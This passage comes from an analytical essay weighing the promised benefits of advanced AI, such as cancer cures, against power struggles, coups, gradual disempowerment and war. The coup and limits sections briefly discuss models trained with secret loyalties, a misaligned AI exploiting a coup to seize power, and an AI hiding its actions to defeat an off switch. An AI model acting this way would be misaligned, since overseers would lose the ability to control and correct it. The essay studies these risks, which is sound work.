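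Scientists can also use general models while keeping people in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, use Claude agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate projects. Biohub's *AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* describes the Virtual Lab, in which a human scientist guides a team of AI agents with different specialities. The agents designed antibody fragments against newer variants of the COVID virus, and people then made and tested the fragments.

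A third route is more money and better rules for ordinary research. Emilia Javorsky, a doctor and scientist, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. No cancer dataset is as good as the protein structures that AlphaFold was trained on. According to Transformer, measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell evolve. Many older results are in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, with important details missing.

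Governments could pay for better data now, without waiting for smarter AI. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer programme and so stands to benefit from such spending, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years. He doesn't think AI alone will solve cancer.

### Tegmark's and Aguirre's proposals

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky also works. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it would suit all three if the benefits could be had without it, while the opposite conclusion would suit AI companies.

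In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, Tegmark defines "tool AI" as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He would regulate it as governments already regulate drugs and aircraft, allowing any tool that meets national safety standards and setting lighter rules for less dangerous ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, would have to wait until its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe. He gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose risk of a meltdown has to be below 0.0001% a year.

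A standard like that would be hard for AGI to meet. Even for slow AI progress, experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. That is about 0.027% a year over 74 years, or 270 times the limit for a reactor. Tegmark accepts that people might have to wait a couple of decades for beneficial AGI, and thinks the wait would be worth it.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, classifies AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one of them is usually fairly safe. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at the board game Go but useless at anything else. Systems with two are more useful but need careful management. Aguirre would prohibit systems that are strong in all three. Tegmark now uses much the same scheme, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*.

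In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that people should make the important decisions and that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee. The guarantee would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, ideally a mathematical proof that, for example, people can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend this to much larger ones. This year's mathematical results make that more realistic, though "under human control" may be harder to define precisely than to prove.

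Aguirre thinks AI tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, because the world already has millions of capable scientists who could use them. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He still favours waiting, because people can build AGI later but can't undo a catastrophe, and he says almost everyone would still get the benefits. That overstates how many people would benefit if the wait lasts the 20 years Tegmark suggests, since about 60 million people die each year, or roughly 1.2 billion over that period.

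Both proposals also predate today's models. Aguirre thought tools would probably be manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Today's agents arguably have all three properties already. If so, Aguirre's limit would now restrict systems that people use every day.

### The case for more general and autonomous AI

Amodei's main reply is that a tool speeds up only the part of research it is used for, while powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job. He regards AlphaFold as a proof of principle, but calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

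In Benjamin Jones's model of research, a tenfold speed-up depends on AI taking over about half of the remaining human tasks, which supports Amodei on breadth. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses a related reason to want general systems, since the biggest advances may come from combining fields. Large teams of agents found this year's proofs with little human help, which is also good evidence for autonomy.

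But these arguments mostly support general and autonomous AI, and only partly superhuman AI. Many copies of a model no better than a competent researcher could do many of the same tasks under human supervision, though the need for supervision would limit the gain. If scientists spent only half their time checking, the earlier ceiling of a tenfold gain for easily checked work would fall to about fivefold. Slow experiments would reduce the gain further. Supervised AI would therefore probably fall short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up, but it could still make a large difference.

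Today's tools may not be good enough even for that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often criticises AI companies' claims, agrees with Javorsky that drug development needs reform, but says beating cancer will also take AI that reasons better about chemistry, physics and biology.

Companies also have commercial reasons to build more than tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that AI that acts will outcompete AI that only gives advice, because an advisory system has to wait for people and has less control over what it learns from. A general model can also be sold to every industry, so it has far more potential customers than a protein model. Hassabis, who gave AlphaFold away, has described AI's setting as "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

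Competition makes it likely that companies will build general, autonomous systems, but it isn't evidence that patients need them. Tegmark and Aguirre want binding rules partly because a company that held back alone would lose business to its rivals.

### Lives lost while slower methods catch up

In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, Javorsky disputes the argument that superintelligence could cure cancer and that delaying it would therefore lead to more deaths. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, suggested that AGI could bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040 even if clinical trials stayed slow.

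Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, without much help from AI, the 95% reduction he hopes for would take about 150 years, so the date of 2200 is less strange than it looks. If better tools, data and rules doubled the pace, the reduction would take about 75 years. At ten times the pace, it would take 15.

When deaths fall by a constant percentage each year, their future total is roughly

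total future deaths ≈ deaths this year / yearly rate of decline

On these assumptions, doubling the rate prevents half of all future cancer deaths, and a tenfold increase prevents 90%. Tools that only doubled the rate would therefore provide 56% (50/90) of the benefit of a tenfold increase.

Transformer reports that more than 188,000 people die of cancer each week, or about 9.8 million a year. If that annual number fell by 4% a year, future deaths would total about 245 million, compared with about 49 million if it fell by 20% a year, a difference of nearly 200 million. The true totals would probably be higher because the world's population is growing and ageing. But the comparison assumes that the tenfold acceleration starts immediately and that nothing goes wrong.

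Some people at high risk of disease would accept a delay. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if it let people approach AI more carefully. Someone with only months to live could reasonably disagree. Waiting also does less harm if slower methods lengthen lives in the meantime, since more people would survive to benefit from a safer superintelligence.

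### Which benefits seem to need which AI

The table is a rough judgement based on what currently holds back each benefit.

| Benefit | Main obstacles | AI it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Protein design | Few, where data are good | Specialised systems, plus general models for unusual molecules |
| Trial reform | Laws, money and the time patients take to respond | None for most changes |
| A cure for Alzheimer's | Unknown causes and slow experiments | Probably general models; the need for autonomy or superhuman ability is unclear |
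| Reversal of ageing | The whole body's complexity and tests that take decades | General and fairly autonomous AI, perhaps superhuman if it is to happen soon |
| An end to poverty | Weak institutions, corruption and lack of money | None in principle, though general models could help |

Reforming clinical trials requires political agreement more than AI. Transformer contrasts Amodei, who wants less demanding trials for promising drugs, with the scientist Ruxandra Teslo, who wants more and faster early trials in people. Governments could try either approach now.

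It is less clear whether curing Alzheimer's requires superintelligence. A specialised system needs a well-defined task, such as predicting a protein's shape, and nobody knows which prediction would lead to a cure. Amodei expects better measuring instruments to reveal the cause, after which fairly simple treatments might prevent the disease. People or human-level AI might be able to invent those instruments. Amodei is less hopeful about reversing existing damage, so curing current patients may require much more than preventing the disease.

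Reversing ageing is the benefit most likely to require superhuman AI, because ageing involves every organ and researchers have little room for failed experiments. But even with superintelligence, researchers would have to wait for some results. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers can't practically scale up measurements of primate lifespans.

Countries have already escaped poverty without AI. Amodei notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year under human planners, half the rate in his dream scenario. He doubts that governments will, or should, hand economic policy to an AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also prefer tool-like systems, but because they think an economy built around endless growth would make advanced AI more dangerous. Many people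 in poor countries would not share their objection to growth as a goal.

### Comparisons of specialised and general systems

A good test would give the same biomedical problem, data and budget to scientists with specialised tools, a supervised general model and an autonomous one, and check the results in patients. Nobody seems to have done this, and smaller comparisons have had mixed results.

*Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (Ajala, Ashimiyu-Abdusalam and Adesina, 2026) tested how well models predict which molecules would act against malaria parasites, using molecules unlike those in the training data. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above an inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5. TxGemma, which was trained on medical data and then on malaria data, scored 0.731. The general models o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored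 about 0.59 and 0.53.

Those general models date from 2025 and were given only three to five examples. TxGemma is also built on a general language model, and without the malaria training it scored 0.499. The result therefore shows the value of relevant training data more than that of a narrow design.

General models do better in some other tests. Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, had a language model operate Rosetta, a physics-based program for designing proteins. The model matched two specialised systems at finding sequences that fold into a given shape, and it could also use amino acids outside the standard 20, which those systems can't handle. The specialised systems cost far less to run. The general model sometimes wrote commands that did the opposite of what it had planned, until the team simplified the program's language. The team checked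 the designs only by computer simulation, so nobody yet knows how well they work in a laboratory.

In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by that model's developers, the general model scored 78.1 at predicting how brightly proteins glow, compared with 2.6 for a smaller, specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about experimental images, 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for four science models. In both cases the general models' advantage may come from their size or training methods. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) found that specialised training helps unevenly on protein tasks written in ordinary language.

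These comparisons provide some evidence about generality, very little about autonomy and none about superintelligence. Phase 2 trials would provide more decisive evidence if drugs against targets chosen by autonomous AI succeeded more often than drugs against targets chosen by scientists with good tools. A modest advantage would take years to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 29% to 40%, researchers would need about 290 completed trials in each group. If autonomous AI raised the rate to 60%, they would need only about 36 in each.

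## Struggles for power over and through AI

AI systems that can find cures would also be useful to generals, police forces and people planning a coup. The sixth premise of the optimistic case is that no power struggle destroys the gains from AI or lets one group capture them. This premise could fail if states race each other for a military lead, if a small group uses AI to seize a state, or if people slowly lose influence once governments and companies no longer need their work. An AI that sought power for itself could make any of these worse.

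Amodei doubts that AI will favour democracy and peace the way it favours health, because opponents in a conflict, such as rival governments, can use AI too.

### The race between states

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines that one country's military controls powerful AI and no other country has anything comparable. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. That country could have swarms of armed drones, hack almost any computer, tailor propaganda to each person, and take strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

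A small lead could become a large one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose one state is four months ahead when its AI makes research ten times faster. By the time its rival gets the same speed-up, the leader has made 40 months of progress at the old pace. This assumes that the speed-up comes all at once and that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work. Amodei guesses in his June 2026 essay that a three-year gap could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. China's best published models are only some months behind American ones, so nobody has such a lead yet.

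Nuclear weapons might protect the weaker side, which could threaten to launch them if attacked. Amodei isn't sure this would work. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might also let one country take over another without any one moment that seemed to justify a launch. He admits that these things may not be feasible. But a government that believed it was about to lose its deterrent would have a reason to strike early, even if it was wrong about what AI could do.

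### The entente and its critics

Amodei's answer is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets ahead in AI and uses its lead to spread democracy. In the 2024 version, members would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. The holdouts would become more and more isolated until they preferred to join. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

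The 2026 version puts more emphasis on shared rules. Members would coordinate safety standards, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home, while keeping authority over their own affairs. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards.

This plan is in some tension with the fifth premise, that the benefits reach everyone. The coalition can use the benefits as an incentive to join only if it can withhold them, so patients in countries that refused to join might wait longer for new treatments.

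Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan, because chip restrictions hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company that works for US immigration authorities. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies "childlike" and argues that this division makes an arms race necessary.

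Tegmark, who campaigns against building superintelligence, makes a more specific objection in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either builds it. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He wants each government to set safety standards out of self-interest, since neither wants its own machines to overthrow it. The two could then press other countries to follow.

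Whether racing or slowing down is better depends heavily on how likely each is to fail. Suppose that a race ends in loss of control 20% of the time, and that democracies win 80% of the remaining races. The chance of a good result is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Suppose that an agreement to slow down reduces the risk of losing control to 5%, but an autocracy might cheat and win, with probability c. The chance of a good result is then

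0.95 × (1 − c)

Slowing down is better if c is below about 33%. If racing led to loss of control 60% of the time, which is closer to Tegmark's view, slowing down would be better if c was below about 66%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who fears dictatorship more than runaway AI can reasonably reject Tegmark's plan. The calculation also counts every victory by a democracy as a good result, although a democracy could use its AI against its own citizens.

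### Coups without soldiers

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and martial law ended after about six hours. The Constitutional Court later said the resistance of citizens and the reluctance of the troops and police had made the vote possible.

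*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty, and the company could then sell it to the army. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought, which published the report, specialises in the dangers of rapid AI progress, so it has a professional interest in people taking those dangers seriously.

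A plot is much easier to keep secret when fewer people have to cooperate. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 200 plotters, the chance that nobody talks is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). With ten, it is about 82% (0.98¹⁰). Real plotters choose people they trust, which helps them keep the secret, but one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse. Amodei raises the same concern when he warns of too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army.

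Keeping the strongest models inside AI companies could increase this danger, because few outsiders could check how the companies used them.

More hopefully, Amodei's 2024 essay suggests that AI could help people resist dictators. He imagines everyone having an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. But Milošević fell partly because police and special forces did not carry out orders to stop the crowds. An AI adviser could help protesters organise and persuade, but it would help much less against drones that always follow orders.

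Making AI do what people intend doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that plotters need an AI that reliably pursues their goals, so many methods for aligning AI plausibly make it more useful to them. In principle, developers could avoid this trade-off, for example by training a model to refuse any part in a coup, since the model would still be doing what they intended. But they would have to want that, and the refusal would have to survive attempts to train it away.

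A commenter on the coup report adds that a human coup could make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few people to check it. If so, the two dangers overlap, and good tests for hidden goals in AI systems would help against both.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 ordinary coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, but very few in rich, established democracies. History provides good evidence that it matters when soldiers refuse to cooperate, but much less evidence about how soon an army could do without them.

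### Limits on governments and companies

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes several protections for civil liberties. Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior officers instead of following orders blindly. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. Governments could still use fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but not against their own citizens.

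Amodei also asks the United States to close a gap in its privacy law that lets police and intelligence agencies buy data Americans have shared with private companies. The practice is older than today's AI, but analysing the records of everyone in a country used to take too many people. He would also give anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in the case.

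These rules would partly replace the check provided by soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. They would probably work best against an official tempted to go a little too far. A leader who intended to ignore the courts could ignore these rules too, unless engineers had built the restrictions into the weapons before the crisis and made them hard to remove. An off switch would also fail against an AI with a secret loyalty if the AI hid what it was doing until it was too late to stop it.

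In his January essay, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth on his list of actors to worry about, behind China's ruling party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He warns that companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and suggests that they publicly promise not to build up military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably. Anthropic has an independent trust that is supposed to hold it to its mission, but the cofounders hold a majority of shareholder votes and so still have a lot of power.

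### Losing influence slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a coup or a sudden attack by AI. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives people some influence over both, in addition to their votes. As AI takes over the work, that influence shrinks, and losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, and a government that can ignore them has less reason to protect their incomes.

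More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If taxes on AI companies replaced these taxes, the government would have more reason to please a few companies and less reason to keep millions of workers healthy and educated.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money and need little from their citizens. The comparison is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states also need human soldiers, so they are an incomplete test of how a government would behave if it didn't.

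David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If that is the whole explanation, democracy is in trouble once AI does the work and the fighting. But rich democracies treat pensioners fairly generously, though most pensioners neither work nor fight. Pensioners do vote, so elections may protect people who have no economic leverage, at least while the elections remain honest.

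Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people control a shrinking share of what happens but may still be getting richer and healthier. In an absolute loss, they can no longer secure what they need to live. A relative loss would be easy to overlook because it is compatible with nearly everything the optimists promise, including very long lives.

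Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he argues that the machines' human owners would still receive income after wages disappeared. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. He therefore expects power to end up with a few owners and officials unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves more time to respond than a coup does.

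Davidson seems right about who benefits at first, but legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. The British government still does many things in the king's name, although the king decides almost none of them. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which suggests that leaders would notice and resist a threat to their own position. Ordinary people have a more immediate problem. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone whose labour nobody needs would depend entirely on the state to protect their property or pay them a benefit.

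In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism, that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens each loss of influence, but not the strikes, new laws or changes in public attitudes that might stop it. Jedlička expects major social conflict, perhaps before very advanced AI exists, because people will react to what they think is coming. Such conflict would make a gradual, unopposed loss of influence less likely but a power struggle more likely. Resistance would also be more effective while employers still needed workers, so Davidson's extra time may help less than it appears.

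### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss limits on AI but are still racing each other. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", but that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

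The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approved a thousand targets in an hour would be involved in every decision, but would have less than four seconds to consider each one.

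American companies have made voluntary commitments too, in an accord they signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could help find secret loyalties if companies let them look. But these steps concern how companies control their own systems, and do little to limit what a government does with AI.

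In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, Andy Burnham calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could make it harder to conceal a dangerous system.

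All these proposals do not specify which humans should be in control. A drone army that obeys a single general is under human control, and so is a surveillance system that a president uses against the opposition. Rules against runaway AI would prevent a coup only if they also required several independent people or institutions to approve the most dangerous uses.

### Cures and power compared

The table compares the argument for cures with the three power concerns. The entries on timing and reversibility are rough judgements.

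| | Curing disease | Military race | AI-enabled coup | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Good biological research, plus laboratories and trials | Better weapons, hacking and strategy than a rival | AI that replaces soldiers and officials and obeys a few people | AI that does most paid work, even if no better than people |
| How soon it acts | Usually years after a discovery | Days for hacking, years for a drone army | Hours or days once the systems are in place | Years or decades |
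| Who must cooperate | Patients, doctors, regulators, manufacturers and funders | One government and its suppliers; stopping the race takes rival governments | Perhaps a handful of people | Nobody has to plan it, but many people must act to stop it |
| Whether errors are reversible | Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, but delay costs lives | Perhaps not after a major war or a decisive lead | Perhaps not if nobody left can refuse orders | Probably at first, but less so as people lose leverage |
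| Evidence so far | AlphaFold and good phase 1 results, but few phase 2 results | Export controls and competition, but no decisive lead | Ordinary coups and refusals, but no case with AI | Mixed evidence from oil states |

The evidence that AI could help cure disease is better than the evidence for its dangers, because researchers have tested some of the steps toward cures. But the dangers could arrive sooner, since a new drug needs years of trials, while a stolen password can be used immediately. The need for human cooperation slows medicine down, but it also protects against coups, because plotters have to win over soldiers and officials. Reducing that need would speed up the development of cures, but it would also make coups faster.

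Many of the abilities that make AI beneficial could also help people gain or keep power. An AI that searches millions of medical records for early signs of Alzheimer's could use similar methods to search phone and purchase records for government critics. One that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help an enemy shut them down. A persuasive model could reassure nervous parents about a vaccination or convince voters that an election was stolen.

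The overlap between beneficial uses and uses for gaining or keeping power is smaller for specialised systems. AlphaFold can't run a police force, although better knowledge of proteins could help someone make a biological weapon. The overlap is largest for the AI that Amodei's compressed century depends on, with millions of copies that can do nearly any job without close supervision. These copies could manage thousands of clinical trials, but they could also run the ministries and prisons of a government that had lost the support of its own officials.

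## Whether abundance would make conflict less likely

Some optimists argue that the wealth AI could create would make power struggles less likely. Much of the fighting in history has been over land and other things that one side could gain only at another's expense. If AI made everyone enormously richer, governments and people plotting to seize power would have less reason to risk a fight for a larger share.

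### Drexler's "Paretotopia"

The fullest version of this argument comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) supposed that AI would automate research and production and give humanity about a thousand times today's resources. Even at 30% annual growth, which is near the top of the forecasts, an economy would take 26 years to grow that much.

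He calls the result "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The term covers a range of futures in which nearly everyone is far better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. People's relative wealth could stay the same. In his example, billionaires build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 article with the same title as the talk, Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to its owner. Suppose two sides each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows a thousandfold and they keep equal shares, each gains

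ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9

Raising one side's share from 50% to 99% adds only

ln(0.99 / 0.50) ≈ 0.7

The growth is worth ten times as much as the extra share. Even a loser left with 1% of the new total would be 20 times as rich as today.

Drexler adds that "greed brings risk", because the other side will resist. The table shows how likely success would have to be for an attempt to take 99% to make sense. This assumes that a failed attempt would prevent the growth and leave the greedy side with what it has now.

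| Size of the economy | Gain from keeping half | Gain from taking 99% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 0.4 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 3.0 | 77% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.6 | 91% |

This is a strong argument if fighting would put the growth at risk, because people would then have more to lose by fighting. But the 0.7 is the same in an economy of any size, so on this measure abundance doesn't make a bigger share less attractive. A government that expected the growth to arrive whoever won would be as tempted to take a bigger share as it is today.

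Drexler says his argument depends on decision makers facing the whole expansion as a single choice, but governments may well face it a few years at a time. Over five years of 10% growth, keeping half is worth about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, less than the 0.7 from taking nearly everything. But Drexler also points out that most people would care much more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune, while the two count equally on a logarithmic scale. Leaders who felt the same way would find a larger share less tempting than the formula implies.

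### The bargaining theory of war

States also fight out of fear, even when neither is especially greedy. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, because war is destructive, there should nearly always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer 10 in damage from it. Each can then expect 40 from fighting (0.5 × 100 − 10), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

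Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is that they have secrets and a motive to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its army's quality, partly because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI companies keep their strongest models internal, so two governments could easily misjudge each other in the same way. If each was certain of victory, each would expect 90 from a war, and no split of 100 could satisfy both.

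The other reason is that a state may be unable to make a promise that its rival can believe. Suppose the weaker side has a 50% chance of winning now but expects only a 10% chance once its rival has better AI. For the weaker side,

fighting now = 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

fighting later = 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0

If it waits, its rival can offer it next to nothing, and accepting will be its best option. It therefore does better by attacking now.

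A guaranteed 45 would remove the weaker side's motive to attack, because it expects only 40 from war. Its rival would keep 55, also more than the 40 it could expect from fighting now. But once the balance of power has shifted, the rival could break its word and take all 100, gaining 45. The weaker side, which Fearon calls the declining state, can foresee this and "fears the peace it will have to accept", so it attacks even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

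He sees some of this logic in 1914, when worry about Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doubts it caused the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. A government asked to give up AI chips could reason the same way, since the concession would weaken it in every later negotiation.

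Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future power. In each case, the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power. AI could plausibly cause such a shift if a small lead in research quickly grows into a large one.

An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, no peaceful split is stable if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. AI that could disable an enemy's computers without warning might give an attacker that much of an advantage.

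### What a larger prize changes

Suppose AI makes both the prize and the losses from war ten times larger. For the weaker side, fighting now is then worth 400, waiting is still worth nothing, and a guarantee of 450 would prevent war. Its options rank the same as before, so a credible guarantee matters more than the size of the prize.

The result does change if the cost of war grows faster than the prize. In the original example, the weaker side has no reason to attack if war would cost it 50 or more. Drexler's argument makes most sense on this assumption, because a war that destroyed a thousandfold expansion would cost far more than any share was worth. But AI might also lower the cost of war. If the prize rose to 1,000 and the cost stayed at 10, fighting now would be worth 490 and waiting only 90. A cyberattack that crippled a rival's data centres and killed few people might appear to offer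 a similarly large gain at low cost.

Abundance also makes a guarantee easier to give. If the economy were a thousand times larger, 0.05% of it would equal half of today's. If the stronger side left its rival 1%, it would lose only about 0.01 on Drexler's scale, so a slight concern for its reputation or for other people might be enough to make it keep its word. This seems to me the best reply to Fearon's problem, but it assumes that the stronger side mainly wants wealth. With 1% of that economy, the rival would have ten times today's world output and could buy a great many weapons, so a nervous government might not want to leave it that much.

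On a logarithmic scale, a side that already has plenty gains little by taking more, but the weaker side has more to fear. As its share approaches zero, the value of that share falls without limit, so it should accept very large risks to avoid losing everything.

### Goods that cannot be multiplied

Some things people fight over can't grow a thousandfold. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only one group can rule a state without sharing power. Drexler thinks vast wealth would make competition for status less harmful, since people at the bottom could still live very well, but he says the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic".

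Fearon doubts that many disputes are over things that can't be divided, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Abundance would make such payments easier. But the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, and Fearon notes that probably nobody thought to suggest that the candidates take turns. He also thinks nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it.

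Money may be an even weaker incentive for individual rulers. A dictator who can already buy anything gains little from a thousandfold increase in wealth and could lose power by agreeing to share it. As goods become plentiful, status and power may make up more of what ambitious people still want.

Ordinary people care about rank too. In a survey Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half of the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that some people wouldn't be satisfied if everyone got richer together.

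Some people also want their rivals to lose. Suppose a government subtracts a fraction k of its rival's gain from its own. If both sides become a thousand times richer, it values that growth at 6.9 × (1 − k). If it instead raises its share from 50% to 99%, it gains 0.7 for itself and 3.9 × k from its rival's loss. The larger share is worth more than the growth when k exceeds about 0.58. If k is 1, the government cares only about being ahead and gains nothing from growth that both sides share equally.

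### Wealth, trade and war since 1820

The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820. On Drexler's scale, that growth scores 4.6, two-thirds of the score for a thousandfold increase. Both world wars happened during that period, which shows that rich, fast-growing countries can still fight each other. It isn't a fair test of his argument, though, because the growth took two centuries and no government ever faced it as a single choice.

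Amodei thinks that economic development tends to lead to peace and democracy, but calls this "a very loose trend". He points out that people in about 1900 thought war was a thing of the past, and that American policymakers later expected trade to make China more liberal, which it didn't. Great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other directly since 1945. Wealth may be one reason, but nuclear weapons, which make war enormously destructive, are at least as plausible an explanation.

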